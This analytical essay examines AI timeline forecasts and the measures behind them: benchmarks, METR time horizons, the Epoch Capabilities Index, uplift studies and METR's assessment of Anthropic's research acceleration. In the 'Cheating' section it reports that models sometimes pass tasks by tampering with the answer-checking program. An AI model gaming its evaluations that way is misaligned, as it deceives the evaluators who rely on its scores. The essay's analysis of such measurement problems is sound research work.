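The medians span more than seventy years, and several are already out of date. The table puts the automated coder after the superhuman AI researcher only because the two forecasts were made seven months apart. A company that could do without human researchers could presumably do without human programmers too, so the automated coder should arrive no later. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier, and the large revision came in November.

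### Disagreement about words and about the world

The AI Impacts survey gives the clearest evidence that wording alone can move a date by decades. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people (high-level machine intelligence), they can also do every occupation, since an occupation consists of tasks. Full automation of labour should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the surveyed researchers' answers put it 56 years later. According to Portfolio, the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large, though it thinks differences in definition and framing explain part of it.

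The word "automation" may cause some of the confusion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers to the previous survey as the date when occupations become fully automatable, which concerns what machines can do. Sarma and colleagues describe the same estimate as also requiring economic deployment. If specialists read the question differently, the respondents may have too. Sarma and colleagues add that framing can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

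Whether AGI already exists can depend on how its definition is worded. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked a small sample of 103 researchers about AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said such AI already exists, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Most of these researchers know what the leading models can do, so they probably disagree less about the models than about what counts as "a wide range" or "well-trained".

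Forecasters can also disagree about the date while using the same definition. Zvi uses Lifland and colleagues' definition of a superhuman AI researcher and read the same METR report that persuaded them, but he puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. This disagreement would not change the choice in the running example, because Zvi too would give "late" a low probability. He would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028.

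The disagreement about the world is much larger between Lifland and colleagues and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Lifland and colleagues think AI could well automate all white-collar work before 2028, while the panel's answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

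An organisation can tell the two kinds of disagreement apart by asking each forecaster when they expect both events. If a researcher expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and AGI, as the panel defines it, in 2050, she may not disagree with the panel. If she expects both before 2030, she and the panel disagree about how quickly AI will spread from research to other work, and the organisation can ask what evidence would settle that.

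Repeating a question helps in a similar way. AI Impacts asked almost the same questions in 2023 as in 2022, but the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was thirteen years earlier. A change of wording can't explain that, so either researchers had changed their minds or different researchers had answered.

#### Capability and use

Many plans depend on when people put AI to use rather than on when it becomes capable. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates the two dates separately. It defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. It then estimates the "diffusion gap", the time between AGI's arrival and AI actually doing at least half of those jobs. Because companies need time to adapt AI to their work and overcome regulatory barriers, the post gives the gap only a 50% chance of being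 shorter than ten years. It compares this to the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them.

Adding the two medians gives a date around 2044, but this is only a rough guide, because medians don't strictly add up and the gap may be shorter if AI speeds up its own adoption. The later date matters more to a labour ministry planning retraining for displaced office workers, while the earlier one matters more to a security agency worried about theft of the model. When Anthropic bought computing power, Amodei likewise had to forecast both when powerful AI would exist and when customers would pay for it.

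#### Conditions attached to a forecast

Two of the medians in the table depend on conditions that people often leave out when quoting the figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of existing moves to the late 2050s, interpolating between 2050 and the panel's upper quartile of 2065.

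Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose. An organisation that uses their forecast has to add its own estimate of that possibility, which can reverse its decision. Suppose it sees an 80% chance that the event comes within four years if nobody slows development, and a 30% chance of a deliberate slowdown that delays the event beyond four years. The probability of "early" is then 70% of 80%, or 56%. The probability of "late" rises from 20% to 44%, just above the break-even probability, so the slow plan becomes the better choice.

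### A relevant event or a measurable one

An organisation learns nothing from a forecast that nobody can check when its date comes. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, has forecast "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Suppose that by the end of 2027 AI companies no longer need human researchers but law firms still need lawyers. Whether the forecast came true would depend on which definition of AGI the reader chose, so nobody could score it.

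The Forecasting Research Institute solves this problem by asking when more than half of its panel will agree that AGI exists. That question will have a clear answer even if people can debate whether some systems meet the definition. But forecasters then have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as AI progress.

Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, nevertheless plans around the vaguer threshold of transformative AI. One reader objected that his examples of it could happen years apart and that each was vague. It is unclear, for instance, when an unemployed person becomes permanently unemployable, and people may argue for years about whether AI could take over from humanity. Ord agreed with both points but knew of no precise definition that would serve the same purpose.

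The forecaster wants to know the date by which people must have finished their work on AI, such as solving alignment. Forecasting a precise milestone, such as AI that can replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, doesn't give that date, because the forecaster still has to estimate how long before or after the milestone the real deadline falls. Precise milestones also draw attention to details that hardly matter. The date for 99% of remote jobs depends heavily on the last few jobs, and some of those may stay with people only because the law requires a responsible human or because customers want a personal relationship.

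Ord is right that a precise forecast of the wrong event can mislead a planner. But his own threshold is vague, so a forecaster who expects transformative AI by 2035 may never have to admit a mistake. An organisation can reduce this problem by basing its plan on the event that matters and also forecasting a measurable milestone that should come somewhat earlier, along with the expected gap between the two. Anyone can then score the milestone forecast. The gap remains a guess, but colleagues can challenge it because it is stated explicitly.

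### When the important decisions get made

*Timelines to what?*, a 2026 essay from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, takes Ord's concern with relevance further. It proposes that people who want to influence how AI turns out should forecast when the most important decisions about it will be made. Governments and companies will make important decisions both before and after any capability threshold, and have probably made some already. Focusing on a threshold can tempt people to treat it as a deadline after which nothing counts.

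The essay also adjusts for leverage, which is how much difference a person's effort makes if the decisions come at a given time. The result is a "DIAL distribution", short for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage".

The essay's example is someone choosing between a two-year master's degree in public policy, from January 2027 to December 2028, and going straight into a policy job. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more valuable until the end of 2036, after which it would make no difference. Otherwise, the person is equally productive every year.

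A planner who used only a median date for transformative AI, such as the end of 2033, would find that starting work now and finishing a two-year degree first are equally good. Starting now gives seven years of work before that date. Finishing the degree first gives five years, each worth 1.4 years of work without the degree, which also makes seven. When the essay uses a distribution of dates instead of the median, getting the degree is slightly better.

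The essay uses rough estimates by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt for the timing of decisions. He gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031, but he expects most of the important decisions to come later. The essay then multiplies the share of decisions in each period by that period's leverage and rescales the results to sum to 100%.

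| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13% |

The comparison depends only on the years up to 2036, since the degree makes no difference after that. Without leverage, someone who starts work at once scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. Someone who takes the degree misses the first 15 but scores 1.4 times the remaining 45, which is 63, so the degree is slightly better. With leverage, the years before 2029 count three times as much, so starting at once is clearly better, scoring 45 + 45 = 90 while the degree still scores 63.

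The leverage figures are weak evidence. Coefficient Giving adapted them from the median answers to a somewhat different question in a 2024 internal survey, and according to the essay they may be "totally wrong". But by the break-even test, the conclusion holds with a multiplier well below 3. The degree adds 40% of 45, or 18, and loses the 15 that fall before 2029. The two are equal if effort before 2029 counts 1.2 times as much as effort in the following eight years, and any higher multiplier favours starting work at once. At a multiplier of 3, the degree would have to make each later year twice as valuable to break even.

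So the planner only has to judge whether work before 2029 has at least a fifth more leverage than work in the eight years after it. The essay gives two reasons to think it does. If the important decisions come soon, few people will have worked on the problem, but later many more probably will have, including world leaders. People preparing for the near future also know more about what to expect, such as which companies are likely to build the most powerful AI, how they will build it and which politicians will be in office.

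These reasons apply to some kinds of work more than others. Someone who tests current models for dangerous behaviour benefits from knowing how those models work. But a person who studies how society should share the gains from advanced AI may find a larger audience once the gains exist, and so could reasonably use a multiplier below 1.

A DIAL distribution is even harder to score than a forecast of AGI that leaves the term undefined, because nobody will ever be able to observe that 15% of the important decisions fell before 2029. It also mixes beliefs about AI with opinions about which decisions matter. Two people may agree on when every milestone will arrive and still disagree about the distribution, because one cares most about preventing a catastrophe and the other about what happens afterwards. An organisation that uses the method should write down its forecast, its view of which decisions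 matter and its leverage estimates separately, so that a critic can dispute one without rejecting the rest.

Leverage should also be counted only once. The values of 40 and 100 in the running example already include it. If they did not, and effort counted three times as much in the early case, the quick plan would be worth 120 there instead of 40. The break-even probability of "late" would rise from 40% to 67%, so a forecaster who put "late" at 55% would have to recommend the quick plan.

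## What current measures of AI progress can and cannot show

An organisation that knows which event its decision depends on still needs evidence about how soon that event might happen. It would like to know what AI can do now (its level), how fast AI is improving (its rate) and how far AI is from AGI (its distance). A measure can be good evidence about one of these and useless for another.

### Benchmarks

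A benchmark can quickly become too easy to be useful. When FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics collection, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. Fourteen months later, the best score was 97.6%.

That is a gain of more than six percentage points a month, but it is not the rate of progress in mathematics. Only 2.4 points remain, so the score can barely rise over the next fourteen months, even if models improve faster than ever.

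The two scores also come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected set that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Such errors matter little while models fail nearly every problem. Once models solve most of the sound problems, faulty ones make up much of what they still get wrong, and the score depends more on the quality of the test than on the ability of the model.

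OpenAI found a similar problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults. The model edits the code, and automatic tests check whether it has fixed the fault. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those make up 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer who fixed every fault correctly might score only 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which pushes scores up. Nobody knows the size of either effect well enough to correct for it, and OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability.

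Auditors who examine only a model's failures will find tests that reject good solutions, but they will miss tests that accept bad ones, because those problems count as solved. A thorough audit would also check a sample of the successes. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, also found faulty problems, so replacement benchmarks need checking too.

### Time horizons

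Once METR has a human working time for each of its tasks, it runs a model on all of them and fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success for a task of any length. The curve has the form

odds of success = (*h* ÷ *t*)^*β*

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are 1, or a 50% chance.

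The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These two figures determine the whole curve, with a *β* of about 0.585. On that curve, the model completes about 71% of tasks that take a person one hour, 43% of those that take eight hours and 22% of those that take forty hours. A horizon of nearly five hours therefore doesn't mean that the model reliably completes five-hour tasks, or that it fails at all longer ones.

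The curve is also shallow, so a small change in success rate changes the horizon substantially. If Claude Opus 4.5's success rate on five-hour tasks rose from 50% to 60% and the slope stayed the same, its horizon would double.

#### Changes to the tasks

In January 2026, METR released a larger set of tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. Although the models had not changed, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6. Because newer models' horizons rose and older ones' fell, the doubling time for the trend since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

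At the same time, METR changed the software it uses to run the models. This mattered less overall, but on the old set of tasks it lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. METR thinks some models probably performed slightly better with the old software.

The doubling time also depends on where the trend begins. In METR's data it is 196 days when measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. At those rates, the horizon would become about 3.6, 7 or 17 times as long in a year. Anyone extrapolating the series to a date has to choose among these rates first.

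#### The shortage of long tasks

METR has few tasks hard enough for the newest models. The January set has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest. If those estimates are too high, models will seem to have longer time horizons than they do.

The extra tasks narrowed the uncertainty, reducing the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. Its horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks still had an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. For Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, the interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. When a model completes nearly every task, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to one half. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

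#### Cheating

Models sometimes pass a task by cheating, for instance by tampering with the program that checks the answer. METR's estimate of a model's time horizon is shorter if it counts these attempts as failures than if it counts them as successes. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating.

The highest of these figures is at least 24 times the lowest, partly because the curve is shallow. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable when estimating how much useful work a model will do. But a model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so the lowest figure may understate its ability.

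#### Whether human time measures difficulty

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of claims about AI progress, doubts that the time a task takes a person is a sensible measure of how hard it is for a machine. A calculator instantly multiplies two ten-digit numbers, which takes a person several minutes, but that does not give it a time horizon of several minutes for work in general. Conversely, the visual puzzles that Claude could not solve in 2025 are quick for people but hard for AI.

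METR's scale has some support within its own set of tasks, because models fail more often on tasks that take humans longer. But Marcus is right that this pattern may not extend to other kinds of work. METR chose its tasks to cover skills useful in research and software engineering, and acknowledges that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes. It is therefore misleading to claim that AI "can do sixteen-hour tasks" without specifying that they are tasks of that kind.

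### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark stays useful long enough to track AI progress over many years, so the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from different benchmarks. When enough models have been tested on the same two benchmarks, Epoch AI can estimate how much harder one is than the other and put all the models on a common scale. An exam board can use the same method to compare pupils who sat different papers, if enough pupils sat both.

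It gives each model a single capability score, and gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. It then chooses the values that best reproduce the results that models actually obtained, using an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 would score 50% on it, and each further gain of 10 points would add less to the score than the one before:

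| Capability | Expected benchmark score |
|---|---|
| 140 | 50% |
| 150 | 73% |
| 160 | 88% |
| 170 | 95% |
| 180 | 98% |

The index can therefore show progress that is hard to see in benchmark scores near the ceiling, but faulty questions also distort it more in that range. In this example, if 3% of the answer key were wrong, a model with a capability of 180 would score about 95% and appear to have a capability of 170. Harder benchmarks reduce this risk, as long as enough models take both the old and new tests.

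An index of this kind is most useful for comparing models and for checking whether progress has sped up. The size of a point is arbitrary, so a gain of fifteen points in a year is meaningful only when compared with another gain. If models gained twice as many points this year as last, for example, that suggests progress has sped up.

#### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had sped up. It took four metrics, including the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon and an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and fitted various curves to the data from 2023 onwards. It then compared the curves by cross-validation, which means fitting a curve to part of the data and checking how well it predicts the rest. On three of the four metrics, Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had been faster recently than a single straight line would suggest.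 (For time horizons, a straight line on its scale means a constant doubling time.)

Two straight lines fit those three metrics best overall, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. But several curves that bend steadily upwards also fit individual metrics well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

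Two straight lines would mean that one invention sped up progress and that the pace has been steady since, while a bending curve would mean that progress keeps getting faster. The two descriptions fit the past data almost equally well but lead to very different predictions a few years out. The three metrics are also weaker evidence together than three independent studies would be, because they cover many of the same models and rely on similar kinds of tests.

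### Reported uplift

Uplift is difficult to measure because nobody can observe how long the same person would have taken to do the same task without AI. METR addressed this with a controlled trial in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, though they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

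The trial is now out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness, because the developers used tools from early 2025 on code they already knew well. METR's February progress report (2026) gave newer data on how AI speeds developers up, but these are harder to interpret because many developers no longer want to work without AI. If they withhold from a trial the tasks on which AI would help most, the trial will underestimate AI's effect.

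The finding about self-assessment is likely to hold for longer. The developers thought AI had cut their working time to about 80% of what it would have been, but it had actually raised it to 119%, so their estimate was off by a factor of about 1.5. Other workers using newer tools may not make an error of the same size, or even in the same direction, but the trial shows that people can be badly wrong about their own speed.

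Anthropic's staff have reported far larger effects. The Indian Express notes that the average they reported for the most capable internal model, about twelvefold, was double what employees had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. If staff overestimated by the same proportion as the 2025 developers, the actual effect would be about eightfold.

#### Counting code

Code is easier to count than hours saved. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports later figures from the prospectus. The average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote 90% of contributions to the company's code in September.

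Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what the eightfold increase implied for research. Under standard economic assumptions, every model he tried gave a researcher uplift factor of more than two from coding agents alone. This holds only if each line of code is as good as before and no more long-winded. He presents the result as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

A simpler calculation shows why a large increase in code can produce a modest increase in research. If a researcher spends half her time coding, and AI makes that half 45 times faster while the rest takes as long as before, a job that took 100 hours now takes about 51. She works a little less than twice as fast. If coding had taken 80% of her time, she would work about 4.6 times as fast. The result depends much more on the share of the work that AI speeds up than on whether the code increased 8-fold or 45-fold.

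### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure AI's effect on AI development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic's policy is to take extra precautions once AI roughly doubles the pace of the company's progress. These include making its models harder to steal and monitoring its own AI development. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in August that it did not believe its models had reached that point, and invited METR to examine the claim.

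METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the effort was equivalent to about two and a half people working full time. The staff held about fifteen interviews and studied test results for unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, internal surveys, and the amount of code Anthropic produced. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly for data analysis.

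#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

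Outsiders therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. More disclosure might not have settled the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and the researchers who saw it were unsure how to combine it. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's team had some disagreements. Most people on the project came to think that progress had roughly doubled.

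#### The estimate of 1.9

METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, to estimate the 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This means that Anthropic's models gained about as many points in one year as they previously would have gained in two, not that the newest models are 1.9 times as capable.

METR's estimate depends partly on models that the public can't use. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. He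 thinks that argument no longer works once the internal models are included.

The confidence interval reflects uncertainty under one analysis. According to Bot Mutiny, other choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

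The bottom of that range would mean a real but moderate acceleration, and the top would mean Anthropic was making three years of progress in one. The report is better evidence that progress on the company's models has accelerated than of any particular multiple.

#### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez explains that a hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not account for how long it has lasted. METR also thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, so the 80% applies to October 2026, not the whole year.

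If Anthropic now progresses at 1.9 times its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI adds about 0.7 times the old pace. Without AI, the company would progress at about 1.2 times its old pace. If the overall pace were 1.3 times the old one, AI would be adding only about a quarter of the old pace, and if it were 3 times, AI would be adding 1.6 times the old pace.

This estimate is much less secure than the 1.9. METR could measure the growth in scores by fitting a line to data, but nobody has measured what Anthropic would have achieved in a year without AI. METR reached the 80% by ruling out other causes and weighing interviews and internal records, and readers can't check most of that evidence.

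Staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant to human researchers, although there were signs that it would soon contribute more on its own. METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute, data or new algorithms would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. It was not confident in this conclusion, because its view of these bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

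#### Well-specified tasks

The main estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can check. AI developers can train models on these tasks more easily because a program can check whether the model succeeded. Progress on these tasks may be only weakly related to progress on work such as deciding which research question to pursue. METR was even less certain how far the acceleration applied to broader and less clearly defined tasks.

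METR listed this focus on checkable tasks among the reasons its estimate might be too high. Another was that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later period look fast. But the estimate might also be too low, because some growth rates seemed to have risen again recently and the index had sometimes risen more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.

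#### A threshold inside the margin of error

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

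In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public document "overall understates the level of acceleration". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small for any of these methods to detect, so a company that publishes only whether it is above or below 2 leaves out the most useful information, which is that it is close to 2.

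McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its progress. On 10 November, the company added a short statement to its listing documents. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as saying that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. The day before, Anthropic had written in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Anthropic relied on a forecast because measurements of existing models could not settle the question.

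### Level, rate and distance

A forecaster can convert a time horizon or an index score into a date for AGI only by assuming which value corresponds to AGI and how the trend will continue.

| Measure | Level | Rate | Distance to AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Good evidence for the tasks tested, if the questions are sound and the model has not seen them | Poor, especially near 0% or 100% | None |
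| Time horizon | Fair for software and research tasks up to about 16 hours | Shows fast growth, but the doubling time depends on the tasks and the starting year | Only with an assumed horizon for AGI |
| ECI | Good for ranking models on benchmark-style tasks | Useful for detecting a change of pace, less so for its exact size | Only with an assumed score for AGI |
| Reported uplift | Weak evidence of how much AI helps individual workers | Weak evidence of how fast a company's models improve | None |
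| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Covers unreleased models, but Anthropic redacted much of the detail | About twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, plausibly 1.3 to 3 times | None directly, though it suggests that AI is speeding up its own development |

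## When a poor measure is better than none, and when it is worse

No measure of AI progress directly shows how far away AGI is, but a weak measure can still help an organisation make better choices. That depends on how often the measure is right and whether the organisation trusts it too much or too little.

### The value of information

The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after seeing a piece of evidence rather than before. In 1966, Ronald Howard, an engineer who helped found decision analysis, showed how to calculate it.

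Suppose an organisation must choose between a slow plan, worth 100 if AGI comes late and nothing if it comes early, and a quick plan, worth 40 either way. If it thinks the two cases are equally likely and has no further evidence, it should choose the slow plan, which has an expected value of 50. If it could learn the truth first, it would get 100 from the slow plan in the late case and 40 from the quick plan in the early case, an average of 70. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 20 to this organisation, and no measure can be worth more than that.

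Now imagine an indicator that gives one of two readings, "early" or "late", and is right with probability *q* in both cases. An organisation that follows it chooses the slow plan after "late" and the quick plan after "early". AGI comes late half the time, and a correct reading then earns 100, which contributes 50*q*. The indicator reads "early" half the time overall, and the quick plan then earns 40, which contributes 20. A wrong reading of "late" earns nothing. The expected value of following the indicator is therefore

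50*q* + 20.

| How often the indicator is right | Expected value of following it | Value of having it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 0 |
| 60% | 50 | 0 |
| 70% | 55 | 5 |
| 80% | 60 | 10 |
| 90% | 65 | 15 |
| 100% | 70 | 20 |

At 60% or below, the indicator is worth nothing, because the organisation does at least as well by ignoring it and choosing the slow plan. The threshold follows from the break-even probability. After an "early" reading from an indicator that is right 60% of the time, there is still a 40% chance of "late", which is exactly where the two plans are equally good. A less reliable indicator leaves that chance above 40%, so no reading can improve the choice. (An indicator that the organisation knew to be wrong more than 60% of the time would be useful again, since it could do the opposite.)

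An indicator's value depends on the organisation's starting estimate. An indicator that is right 70% of the time is worth 9.6 to an organisation that puts the probability of "late" at 40%, but 5 at 50%, 0.4 at 60% and nothing at 80%. At 80%, only an indicator that was right more than about 86% of the time could change the organisation's choice. Weak evidence is therefore most useful to an organisation whose estimate is already near the break-even point.

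### Why free evidence should not hurt

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence can't lower a reasoner's expected payoff if she knows how reliable the evidence is and revises her beliefs correctly. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds two forerunners of the proof: an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

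The idea behind the proof is simple. A reasoner who chooses before seeing the evidence has to take one option, whatever the evidence would have shown. If she waits, she can take the best option for each possible reading. She could also take the same option after every reading, which would give her exactly what she would have got by choosing first. Waiting therefore can't be worse in expectation, and it is better if some reading would change her choice. In symbols,

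Σ P(*e*) × max EU(*a* | *e*) ≥ max Σ P(*e*) × EU(*a* | *e*),

where *e* stands for a possible reading, *a* for an option, P for probability and EU for expected value. With the indicator that is right 70% of the time, the slow plan is worth 70 after "late" and 30 after "early". Someone who commits to it in advance gets the average, 50. Someone who waits can replace the 30 with the quick plan's 40, and gets 55.

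Good assumed that the reasoner learns each reading for certain. That is often unrealistic for AI. METR's estimate of one model's time horizon, for example, ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how METR treated cheating. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended Good's result to uncertain evidence, so doubt about a reading is not in itself a reason to ignore it.

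In the early 1950s, the American statistician David Blackwell showed that one source of evidence is at least as good as another for every possible decision exactly when someone could reproduce the worse source by adding random noise to the better one. For example, reversing a quarter of the readings at random from an indicator that is right 90% of the time produces one that is right 70% of the time, so the original indicator is at least as good for any decision.

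Many pairs of measures can't be ranked like this. Suppose one alarm sounds in half of the early cases and never in late ones, while a second sounds in every early case and in half of the late ones. In the running example, with even odds, the first alarm is worth 10 and the second is worth 5. If the quick plan were worth 70 instead of 40, the first would be worth nothing and the second 7.5. An organisation therefore can't decide which measure of AI progress is best without specifying the decision it would use the measure for.

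Good's result assumes that the evidence is free and that looking at it doesn't change anything the plans depend on. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz considers it plainly false that an informed decision is always at least as good as an uninformed one. Measures of AI progress can break both assumptions, but their most common problem is that nobody knows how reliable they are.

### Trusting a measure too much

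Suppose the indicator is right only 55% of the time, but the organisation believes it is right 90% of the time. It follows every reading and gets 47.5 on average, which is 2.5 less than if it had ignored the indicator and chosen the quick plan. Because it thinks the indicator is worth 15, it might also pay 10 for it, which would leave it with 37.5.

Trusting an indicator too little does less harm than trusting it too much. An organisation that ignores an indicator that is right 90% of the time misses a gain of 15, but it still gets the 50 it would have had without the indicator. A cautious organisation should therefore assume the lowest reliability it considers plausible when deciding whether to follow an indicator. If the indicator is worth following at that reliability, the organisation will gain more if it proves more reliable.

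Even the lowest plausible estimate of the time to AGI is a matter of judgement, because AGI has not yet arrived and so nobody can check how well benchmark scores predict it. Meteorologists, by contrast, can compare thousands of past rain forecasts with the weather that followed.

People are more likely to trust a result too much when it looks precise. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the physicist who blogs as titotal fitted two curves to METR's time horizons. Each curve had three adjustable parameters, and they fitted the data about equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of only a few months by then. A forecaster who had tried just one curve could have given a date to the nearest month, with no basis in the data for preferring it to the date from the other curve.

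### Other ways that measures mislead

#### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less informative once people have a reason to improve it for its own sake. AI companies advertise their benchmark scores, so they have a reason to train models on tasks that resemble the tests.

Suppose an indicator reads "early" when a model passes a benchmark. At first, models pass in 70% of cases where AGI arrives early and 30% of cases where it arrives late. Once developers train for the benchmark, those figures rise to 90% and 80%. The expected value of following the indicator then falls from 55 to 44, which is lower than the expected value of ignoring it. An organisation that checked the indicator's reliability only before developers began training for the benchmark would not notice the change.

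This is hard to correct for. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy wrote a forecast of transformative AI, known as "biological anchors", for which she had to estimate how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing power that AI needs. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computing power needed to match a 2012 model had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of nearly 70% a year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) recounts that Cotra thought this might be too fast for harder tasks, partly because many researchers can work directly on improving a narrow, well-defined benchmark. She settled on about 30% a year.

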